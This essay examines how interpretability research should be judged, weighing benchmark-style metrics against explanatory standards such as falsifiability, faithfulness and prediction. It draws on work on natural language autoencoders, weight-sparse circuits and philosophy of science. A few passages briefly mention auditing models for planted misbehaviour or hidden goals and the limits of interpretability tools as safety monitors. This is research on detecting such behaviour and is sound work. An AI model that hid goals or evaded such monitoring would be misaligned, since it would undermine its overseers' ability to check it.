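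Jeffares and van der Schaar see little value in explaining puzzles such as double descent and grokking for their own sake. To show how easy such explanations are to produce, they "explain" both puzzles by counting the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters. In their examples the count tracks test performance, but nobody could use it to build a better network. At the other extreme, the full list of a network's arithmetic operations is enough to predict everything it does, but it contains no general lesson. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to use the puzzles to test broad theories, for example about how a model's size affects its errors.

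In Jeffares and van der Schaar's examples, work on grokking led to a more stable version of softmax, a standard mathematical function in neural networks, and ideas from the lottery ticket work influenced methods for making models more efficient. They acknowledge that much of the practical value came as a by-product. They conclude that researchers should aim for it more deliberately, but the same record could support letting researchers follow their curiosity.

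### Does the metric crowd out understanding?

In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that a field cannot measure progress in both understanding and practical results at the same time. An improved metric is easy to see, so it soon becomes the only progress that counts. Interpretability researchers have the extra burden of working with a model's internals, yet they have to compete with people who don't. The projects that survive are therefore the ones that beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

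His example is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. If $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation, the fraction of variance explained is

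$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Always guessing the mean gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The team keeps it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries of text, but the descriptions still contain errors. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the description may mention a king who does not appear in the passage. Yogesh also quotes the developers' admission that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the first model might describe things the activation does not contain. He concludes that the tool fails as an account of the mechanism and may also fail as a safety monitor.

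Other methods confirm some of the tool's results. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another test, they edited a description of the model's plan for a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and used the difference between the two versions to steer the model. This worked about half the time. AI agents with the tool were also better than baselines at finding the cause of misbehaviour that researchers had planted in a model.

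Yogesh is right that none of this explains step by step how the model chose Russian or planned its rhyme. But the researchers did learn why the language switching arose, and they could check the answer in the training data. The tool seems most useful as a source of hypotheses. A single tool also can't show that practical metrics are displacing other research. We would need to know which projects get funding and recognition, and here the pragmatists see the opposite imbalance. Orgad and colleagues complain that reviewers accept new methods without any application and dismiss applications as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

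Google DeepMind answers more directly that proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden goal, can measure understanding. It also requires new methods to beat baselines but asks less of projects that aim to explain something. An explanation mainly has to make non-trivial predictions that come true. This distinction would meet the objection if reviewers and managers respected it, but Yogesh has reason to doubt that they would.

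### Newton, Darwin and the unknown payoff

In a comment on DeepMind's statement, a reader called Richard objected to planning research around its effects. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. They might never have started, he added, if they had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. David Bau (2025) answered DeepMind in *In Defense of Curiosity* with a story about Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights.

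DeepMind agrees that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and that some of the field should pursue it. But it thinks too many interpretability researchers already do so because they enjoy it, and that the next researcher to join would therefore do more good on a practical problem. The two-week limit is a point for deciding whether to go on, and people with new ideas may continue. Rohin, another commenter, added that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply to a similar objection that estimates of usefulness are noisy but better than chance, and that researchers and funders rely on them all the time.

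The example of Newton and Darwin also leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing important. And it is an objection to only part of what the pragmatists ask. Newton could derive predictions and check them against the motions of the planets, which is close to DeepMind's minimum standard for an explanation. But he would have failed the further demand for a link between the work and a practical goal, because he could not have said what mechanics would be good for.

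The weight that demand deserves depends partly on how soon results are needed. DeepMind prioritizes work that could be useful within two to five years, because it thinks powerful AI might arrive that soon. It would still emphasize feedback if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps. Richard doubts that the most important discoveries happen this way.

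## The case for judging it as an explanatory science

Some researchers would judge interpretability by whether its explanations survive serious attempts to refute them, even if those explanations have no known use yet.

In 2025 the researcher Zach Furman argued that interpretability needs such standards more than the rest of machine learning does. The freedom that Hardt calls "anything goes" extends to weak experiments and careless statistics, and Furman argued that machine learning can tolerate these only because benchmarks filter out bad ideas.

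Suppose researchers propose 100 new methods, of which ten work. Careless experiments give good results for all ten, but also for 30 of the other 90, so 30 of the 40 apparent successes are false. In image classification, researchers soon drop most of those 30 because they do not improve results on the shared test. Interpretability has no score that measures whether a network's internals now make sense, so all 40 stay in circulation until someone checks them. Interpretability researchers who copy the quick experiments of image classification without a shared test to filter the results are likely to deceive themselves.

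Furman thinks this has already happened several times. Saliency maps, attempts to interpret single neurons and sparse autoencoders each caused excitement, which faded when researchers later found that many of the insights were noise or held only in hand-picked cases. He grants that this summary is a little harsh, and that sparse autoencoders may still prove useful. But the time spent debunking false results is lost, and he suggests net progress may even be negative.

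Casper had made a similar diagnosis two years earlier and wanted to build the missing filter. Furman doubts that people could trust a benchmark for explanations the way they trust ordinary benchmarks. He would start from the methods of physics or neuroscience, although he cites a study in which the standard tools of neuroscience failed to explain a simple microprocessor, and he leaves open which methods to borrow. In the meantime, he wants researchers to ask before they publish where they could be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it. Other researchers have more definite standards but disagree about what they should be.

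### Complete explanations of small circuits

Leo Gao's reply to DeepMind, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares pursuing this goal to using a proper debugger. A programmer who prints a few values to find a bug learns little from each run and may form a misleading picture, while a debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety technique works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

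Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal, and he describes two kinds of test. For a feature, they write down when it should be active, replace its real activations with ones computed from that description, and check whether the model performs as well as before. For a circuit, they can use *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swaps should make no difference.

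Every technique currently scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can devise. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and Gao sees progress as passing stronger and stronger ones. He admits that the incentives are poor, because a paper that finds a familiar kind of circuit under a stricter test looks no more impressive than the earlier paper.

His main example is an OpenAI paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, nearly all the weights (the strengths of the connections) are nonzero, so everything affects everything else. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

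The team then measured how small a part of the model is enough for a simple task. It wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure removes as many nodes as it can, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels through which components exchange information. "Removing" a node means freezing it at its average value over the training data. The circuit that remains must keep its loss, a measure of error, down to 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$. If the circuit for task $t$ has $s_t$ connections, the model's overall score is the geometric mean

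$$S = (s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{20})^{1/20},$$

and lower is better. Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. When the team removed only the nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

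Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because doubling the length of the text without adding open brackets halves the average. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one. The team tested both predictions, and the model made both mistakes. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

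This is much more complete than earlier results. Gao recalls a 2022 circuit for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity that contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the OpenAI team built new models to be easy to explain, while the earlier researchers were explaining an existing one. The new models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights make sense even one at a time, a far larger share than in dense models.

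The score $S$ is also a metric, and researchers could use it to rank training methods on a leaderboard if the tasks and level of ability were fixed. It differs from an ordinary benchmark mainly because Gao expects researchers to find flaws in each metric and replace it with a stricter one. Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, and freezing nodes at their averages as an imperfect test of faithfulness.

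### Requirements for a single claim

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using interpretability to evaluate models and sets three requirements for trusting interpretability claims. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning some experiment could show it to be wrong. It must be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the work or vary the inputs. It must also be predictive, so that people can use it to anticipate failures nobody has yet seen.

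They give the example of a model that uses the masculine form for the doctor when it translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Researchers trace the choice to one neuron. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Then "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" fit the data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Repeating the experiment on similar sentences will not distinguish the two claims. Researchers need a sentence about a male nurse, because the claims predict different activations for it.

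Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their requirements:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models predict using concepts that experts have labelled. A doctor can correct one of these concepts in the model's reading of a knee X-ray and see whether the diagnosis improves, so claims about these concepts are easy to test. But the labels rarely carry over to other tasks. Explanations based on attention, meaning which parts of the input a model attends to, may help intuition but often make no claim that an experiment could refute. The features that sparse autoencoders find depend on the data. For example, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations,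 but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

None of the four families meets all three requirements. However, the marks are judgements about whole families, and a careful probing experiment may meet requirements that a careless one does not.

### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can both look acceptable and still contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two teams that appeared to have valid explanations of the same model, with incompatible mechanisms. To choose between such rivals they turn to the philosophy of science for *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on four traditions:

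- On the Bayesian account, a good explanation makes the observed data probable, was plausible beforehand, and rules out many other possible observations.
- The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take fruitfulness to mean success on data that nobody used in forming the explanation.
- The physicist David Deutsch, building on Karl Popper's demand for falsifiability, adds that a good explanation is *hard to vary*: people cannot easily adjust it to fit whatever they observe.
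- The nomological account, which goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give many of these virtues a mathematical definition. For instance, *co-explanation* measures how well an explanation $E$ connects several observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, beyond accounting for each one separately:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \cdots P(x_n \mid E)}.$$

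Suppose that, according to an explanation, two tasks depend on the same unidentified component. If researchers ablate a candidate component, the explanation predicts that both tasks will fail with probability 1/2 and that neither will fail with probability 1/2. If both fail, the numerator is the joint probability, 1/2, and the denominator is the product of the two tasks' separate probabilities of failing, 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the explanation receives one bit of credit for linking the tasks.

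Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by subtracting its complexity, $k(E)$, from the logarithm of its accuracy, $\log P(x \mid E)$, and call it hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. Sparse autoencoders do badly by this standard, because some of their features hardly affect the model's output and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits have a different weakness, which is that researchers usually study them one at a time, with no general principles for which circuits to expect or how they fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

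They see more promise in *compact proofs*, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's accuracy. For example, a network meant to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them would establish its exact accuracy without explaining anything. A proof based on the claim that the network gives more attention to larger numbers might need to compare only the $64^2 = 4{,}096$ pairs of numbers and put a limit on the effect of everything else. If the claim leaves out something important, that remaining effect will be large and the guarantee will be weak.

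Researchers can use compact proofs to judge an explanation by the strength of the guarantee it gives about a model's performance and the amount of computation needed to prove it. The method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, and those that miss the causal mechanism generally give no useful guarantee. In 2024 Jason Gross and co-workers found that more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees and shorter proofs. But nobody yet knows how to obtain useful guarantees for much larger models. Compact proofs also produce numbers that people could rank, so this way of judging explanations is still close to a benchmark.

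The philosophical framework rests on the view that interpretability is a natural science, although an odd one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every number in a network and can repeat any experiment exactly, but still need experiments to find out how the network works. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation produce the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match. For example, a description of merge sort is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to a bubble-sort program.

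### A physics of training

The general laws that Ayonrinde and Jaburi miss in interpretability may come from the study of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, believe that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is beginning to emerge. They call it *learning mechanics*. In physics, forces move objects through space. In training, a network moves through the space of its possible parameter settings, in the simplest case by the rule

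$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $L$ for the error on the training data and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Researchers know the rule and can record every quantity in it. The difficulty is that millions of parameters interact with complicated data.

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be:

- *fundamental*, deriving its results from the basic rules of training;
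- *mathematical*, with unambiguous statements about quantities;
- *predictive*, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check;
- *comprehensive*, covering the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in one picture, though not in every detail;
- *intuitive*, giving simple insight in place of technical complexity;
- *useful*, for example by reducing trial and error in training and supporting work on AI safety;
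- *humble*, with clear limits on where it applies.

They find parallels to physics in current research. Deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks, are simple enough to solve exactly, like the hydrogen atom. Theorists study infinitely wide networks for much the same reason that physicists study systems with infinitely many particles. *Scaling laws*, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data, resemble empirical regularities such as Boyle's law for gases.

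In this comparison, interpretability is the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics is its physics, and Simon and colleagues expect each to help the other. They don't ask interpretability to meet the standards of physics, and doing so would be a mistake. A scaling law may predict a larger model's error rate before anyone trains the model, but it doesn't explain how the model closes a quotation. Simon and colleagues also expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, which often have the circuits researchers understand best.

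### Can an explanation fail?

With so many standards, a critic may suspect that every explanation will meet one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that virtues can conflict, and that simplicity alone has at least three measures: the number of things an explanation postulates, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. A researcher whose explanation is inaccurate can still praise its simplicity, and choose the measure by which it looks simplest.

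In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) deny that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and which level matters most depends on the question. Similarly, if one sparse autoencoder finds a broad feature and a larger one splits it into several narrow ones, neither is necessarily wrong. But Williams and colleagues still require a division to support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Two accounts at different levels of detail can both meet that requirement, but if they predict different results from the same ablation, at least one is wrong.

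A commenter on Gao's post makes the opposite complaint about his goal. The commenter considers full understanding unattainable because a person cannot hold all the detail in a large model, and would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else to be certain of even one answer. If Gao settles for answers that are well supported but not certain, the commenter sees little difference between his approach and DeepMind's pragmatic one. The scores of zero partly support this objection, since a test that everything fails cannot distinguish good work from bad. Gao's series of progressively harder tests is a reasonable response, provided that researchers agree on the next test before they see who passes it.

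The best evidence that an explanation can fail comes from a re-examination of the sparse circuits. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then applied the pruning procedure to a nonsense task, where a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" had to continue with "is" after a boy's name and "when" after a girl's. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although nobody had trained the model to do this. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.

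Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The examples used for pruning always paired a boy with a girl, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that were accurate enough. Many of these circuits followed the second rule and failed on the same-gender sentences.

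These circuits scored well on size and task loss, but they misrepresented the model. Drori blames the pruning procedure, not sparse training itself, and concludes that researchers should not simply try to improve their scores on this measure. Drori had done so too, setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The results therefore do not show that OpenAI's own circuits are wrong. The bracket circuit is less open to this doubt than most, because the full model made the mistakes that the circuit predicted.

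A commenter who had met the same problem in related work explained that, in a large enough network, a procedure can choose deletions whose effects cancel out to give the right answer. The commenter suggested a harder test, in which an automatic adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete to do as much damage as possible. A correct circuit should still work after these deletions. The adversary needs some restrictions, or it can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.

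Researchers have also found that *cross-layer transcoders*, a popular type of auxiliary network for tracing circuits in language models, can give wrong explanations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoders could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The outputs matched, but the explanation was wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness is meant to identify this kind of failure.

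So general lists of virtues are loose, because they set no threshold for failure, but researchers can use them to design experiments that do. Such experiments take more work than a leaderboard, which applies the same test to every entry with almost no extra work. Although OpenAI had released code and model weights, Drori still had to train new models, write a version of the pruning procedure and invent tasks that might expose its flaws. Most interpretability papers will get this kind of scrutiny only if someone thinks they are worth the effort.

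## Whether better prediction amounts to better understanding

Drori identified the unfaithful circuits by deriving predictions from them and checking these against the full model. A failed prediction can therefore show that an explanation is wrong. It is harder to tell whether better predictions also amount to better understanding. If they do, a leaderboard can measure understanding too, and interpretability doesn't need a separate standard.

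### Hempel's symmetry and the flagpole

Carl Hempel came close to accepting this. In a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim, he argued that explanations and predictions share one logical form. Both start from general laws $L_1, \dots, L_r$ and particular circumstances $C_1, \dots, C_k$, and deduce an event $E$:

$$L_1, \dots, L_r,\; C_1, \dots, C_k \;\vdash\; E.$$

If $E$ has already happened, the argument explains it. If someone makes the deduction beforehand, the same argument predicts it.

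Hempel gives the example of a lift pump, which cannot raise water more than about 34 feet, a limit that had puzzled Galileo. His pupil Torricelli proposed that air has weight and pushes water up the pipe until the column of water balances it. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so a column of mercury should stop at 34/14 feet, or a little under two and a half. Torricelli tried it, and it did. A few years later, Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury tube up a mountain, where less air presses down, and the column became shorter, as Torricelli's explanation required.

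Hempel divided his thesis into two claims: every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He firmly defended the first claim against Michael Scriven, who had objected that syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, a brain disease with no other cause. Most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the syphilis would have predicted that the patient would not get it. Hempel replied that syphilis alone is therefore not an adequate explanation, just as having bought a ticket does not explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. The reply also applies to many ablation results, which identify a component that a behaviour needs but leave out most of the explanation.

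Hempel was less sure that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, and the best-known counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, a pole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$. At 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole has a ten-metre shadow. We can calculate the shadow from the pole or the pole from the shadow, and both calculations fit Hempel's form, but only the first is an explanation. *Robert Marchand is not only a good cyclist at his age* (2017), a philosophy blog post, quotes Wesley Salmon's diagnosis that a causal process is involved, since the pole blocks sunlight before it reaches the ground. According to the post, Hempel never revised his theory in response.

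Hempel discussed similar cases, such as the small white spots inside the cheeks that predict measles but do not explain the fever that follows. He suggested that the link between the spots and the fever might not be a true law, because a doctor could perhaps produce the spots with a small local injection of the virus without causing the full disease. This anticipates a now common answer to the flagpole problem, that explanations cover what would happen if someone intervened. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens its shadow by two metres when the sun is at 45 degrees, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip leaves the pole unchanged.

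A successful probe may predict without explaining. Leaderboard scores are even further removed from the mechanism, because they measure the network's own predictions. A classifier that labels a photograph "dog" is predicting what a person would call it, whereas an explanation of the classifier lets people predict what the classifier will do. Networks can become much better at labelling photographs without people becoming any better at predicting how networks will behave.

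### Four accounts of scientific progress

Philosophers have also asked what makes a change in science an improvement. In *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén compares four answers, including his own. Two examples show how the answers differ. In the first, a new image classifier gains two points on a leaderboard, with enough test images to rule out luck. In the second, researchers discover that a small language model computes how many brackets to write by averaging a signal over the preceding text, but the discovery doesn't improve any score.

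**Truthlikeness.** Karl Popper and Ilkka Niiniluoto hold that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth, even if the old and new theories are both false. Thomson's, Rutherford's and Bohr's models of the atom fit this account, since each improved on its predecessor but was still partly wrong. The bracket discovery is progress if it is closer to the truth than what researchers believed before. The leaderboard gain also adds a truth about how well a design works, though not about why it works. Dellsén thinks the account counts too much as progress. In *The Noetic Approach* he cites a close correlation between margarine consumption and divorce in Maine from 2000 to 2009. People who accept the correlation have more true beliefs but don't understand margarine or divorce any better.

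Closeness to the truth also depends on the language used to measure it, as David Miller has long objected. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann forecasts cold, dry and still, making three mistakes, while Ben forecasts cold, rainy and windy, making one. Now describe the same weather by three different questions: whether it is hot, whether heat goes with rain (hot and rainy, or cold and dry), and whether heat goes with wind (hot and windy, or cold and still). The true answers are yes, yes and yes. Ann's answers are no, yes and yes, and Ben's are no, no and no, so Ann now makes one mistake and Ben makes three, although neither has changed their forecast. Interpretability has a version of this problem whenever two sparse autoencoders divide the same activations into different features.

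On the problem-solving account of Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, a field progresses when it leaves fewer or less important problems unsolved, by its own standards. The leaderboard gain is clear progress in image classification, where researchers treat the error rate as the problem. The bracket discovery is progress for people who want to know how models write code, but perhaps not for anyone else. So the account gives no way to choose which standard interpretability ought to adopt. It also doesn't require solutions to be true. Alexander Bird objects that because the medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme believed hot goat's blood could split diamonds, a theory of how it does so would have counted as progress. Saliency maps would likewise have counted as progress for as long as people trusted them.

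Laudan defines scientific progress by problem-solving because we can check whether a theory solves a problem but not whether it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), he requires any rational goal to be "effectively recognizable", meaning that routine tests show when we have come closer to it. A leaderboard score meets this requirement about as well as anything could. *Scientific Progress* replies that people may reasonably keep a goal they cannot test in this way, as long as they have decent indicators of progress towards it. But an indicator of progress is not a definition of it. Publication and citation counts fail as definitions because they don't reflect what the publications claim, and a leaderboard score similarly doesn't reflect how the winning system works.

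Bird himself holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, which requires claims to be true, believed and justified. The leaderboard gain adds a little knowledge, because the held-out data justify the claim that the new classifier is more accurate. The bracket discovery adds knowledge only if the evidence for it is good enough. Bird gives the example of René Blondlot, a French physicist who concluded from unreliable observations that he had discovered a new radiation, N-rays. Bird says this would not have been progress even if N-rays had turned out to exist. Casper could likewise object that an explanation resting on a few attractive pictures is not progress, even if it turns out to be true.

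Hardly any theory is exactly true, so Bird counts the weaker truths that a false theory implies. For example, the claim that the model simply averages the signal may be wrong in detail, but it correctly implies that a higher average makes a second bracket more likely.

Dellsén defines understanding as the grasp of an accurate and comprehensive model of what something depends on and what it doesn't. A pendulum of length $L$ takes about $T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ to swing back and forth, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. People who grasp this know that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and that its weight makes no difference. On this account, science progresses when researchers publish information that lets people improve such models. The bracket discovery does this whether or not anyone uses it, since it links the neural network's choice to the length of the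 text and to stray brackets. A two-point gain on a leaderboard does not show what the accuracy depends on. It may still *promote* progress, in Dellsén's terms, if it leads someone to find out.

Dellsén also counts reliable prediction as a sign of understanding. Someone who uses a barometer to predict storms has grasped a real dependence, even if they don't know that air pressure explains both the reading and the storm. A better classifier might therefore be progress. But Dellsén's *Understanding scientific progress* (2021) separates progress on a particular topic from progress overall, and a better classifier may improve predictions of how people label photographs without improving our understanding of classifiers.

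A reader can reject the rule that only higher scores count without accepting Dellsén's account. The bracket discovery can be progress on any of the four accounts, although on Laudan's, researchers in the field must care about the question, and on Bird's, the evidence must be good.

### How a false model can predict better

The statistician Galit Shmueli gives a mathematical reason to keep prediction and explanation apart. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction:

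$$\mathbb{E}\big(Y - \hat f(x)\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \text{bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is noise that no model can remove. Bias comes from using the wrong model, and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$ comes from estimating the model from a limited sample. Someone who wants an explanation tries to eliminate the bias, while a forecaster cares only about the total error and may accept some bias if the estimates then vary less from sample to sample.

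Suppose crop yields depend on fertilizer, sunshine and random noise, and only on those. The true model includes fertilizer and sunshine, and a false one leaves out sunshine. Write $\beta$ for the effect of sunshine, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ for how much sunshine varies between fields, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise and $n$ for the number of fields in the data. If sunshine and fertilizer are uncorrelated, leaving out sunshine adds about $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$ to the squared error, while keeping it adds about $\sigma^2/n$, because we have to estimate one more number. The false model therefore predicts better when

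$$\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $n = 20$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1$, leaving out sunshine adds 0.04 to the expected squared prediction error and keeping it adds 0.05, so the false model predicts better. With 25 fields the two models predict equally well. With 100 the true model predicts better, because keeping sunshine adds only 0.01 while leaving it out still adds 0.04.

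Correlation between the variables can extend this problem beyond small samples, so it may matter even to people who train on millions of photographs. This follows from Shmueli's general condition, which she credits to Wu, Harris and McAuley. If the correlation between sunshine and fertilizer is $\rho$, leaving out sunshine adds only $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)(1-\rho^2)$ to the expected squared error, because fertilizer partly stands in for it. If sunshine has twice the effect it had before, $\beta = 0.4$, and the correlation is 0.9, the increase is $0.16 \times 0.19$, or about 0.03, and with 20 fields the false model still predicts better.

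But the false model now attributes the effect of sunshine to fertilizer. If both variables have a variance of 1 and the real effect of fertilizer is 0.1, the false model will on average estimate it at $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$. A farmer who buys more fertilizer because of this estimate will get less than a quarter of the expected benefit. More data do not correct the estimate. With unlimited data the true model predicts better, but only by about 0.03 on a total squared error of about 1, which is easy to overlook in a ranking. The two models differ far more in their estimates of what adding fertilizer would do, which a test on ordinary fields doesn't measure.

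Shmueli concludes that explanatory and predictive power are separate dimensions, and that researchers should report how a model does on both. Navigators, for example, kept relying on the predictions of Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy long after scientists knew the theory was wrong.

### Prediction as a test of explanations

Explanatory sciences still can't ignore prediction, though Shmueli thinks many of them do. She and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of these had built or tested their predictions properly. She would also use predictive models to measure how much remains to be explained. If a black box predicts far better than the best explanation, the explanation has probably missed something. If the gap is small, better explanations may not add much.

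Imre Lakatos gave prediction a larger role. In his 1970 essay on research programmes, he observed that scientists rarely drop a theory when one prediction fails. They protect its central assumptions and adjust something else, such as a belief about their instruments or about an unseen planet. Lakatos didn't object to this. He called a programme *progressive* if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain failures afterwards. Newton's programme was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict correctly that a comet would return around the end of 1758.

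Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar argued that a prediction can be new even if the fact it predicts was already known, as long as nobody used that fact to construct the theory. Astronomers had known for decades about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's theory accounted for it in 1915. Zahar counted this as a new prediction because Einstein did not build the theory to fit Mercury.

The bracket circuit passes this test because researchers used it to predict mistakes that the model then made. If sparse autoencoders keep missing part of what a model does, and researchers respond only with larger dictionaries that lead to no new predictions, Lakatos would see signs of degeneration. Held-out data meet his demand for new predictions only weakly, because the test photographs, though new to the classifier, come from the same source as the training photographs. Halley's comet was a stronger test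 of Newton's laws, because Newton had applied them mainly to planets and moons.

Judging a research programme by Lakatos's standard takes a long time. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so he could not tell a scientist or a funder when to give up on one.

Heather Douglas argued in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that philosophers were too quick to remove prediction from their theories of explanation after the flagpole and similar examples. In her view, an explanation organizes what people know in a way that helps them think of new predictions, and scientists tell an explanation from a satisfying story by testing those predictions. She thinks every scientific explanation should help people predict something, but she does not revive Hempel's claim that every good prediction explains.

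Biologists can use Darwin's theory of evolution to predict what evidence they will find, even though they can't use it to predict the next species. Neil Shubin and his colleagues wanted a fossil from the transition between fish and land animals, worked out that they should look in rocks about 375 million years old, and found one in the Canadian Arctic in 2004. Evolution therefore only looks like an exception, although Shmueli lists it among the scientific advances that nobody can test for predictive accuracy.

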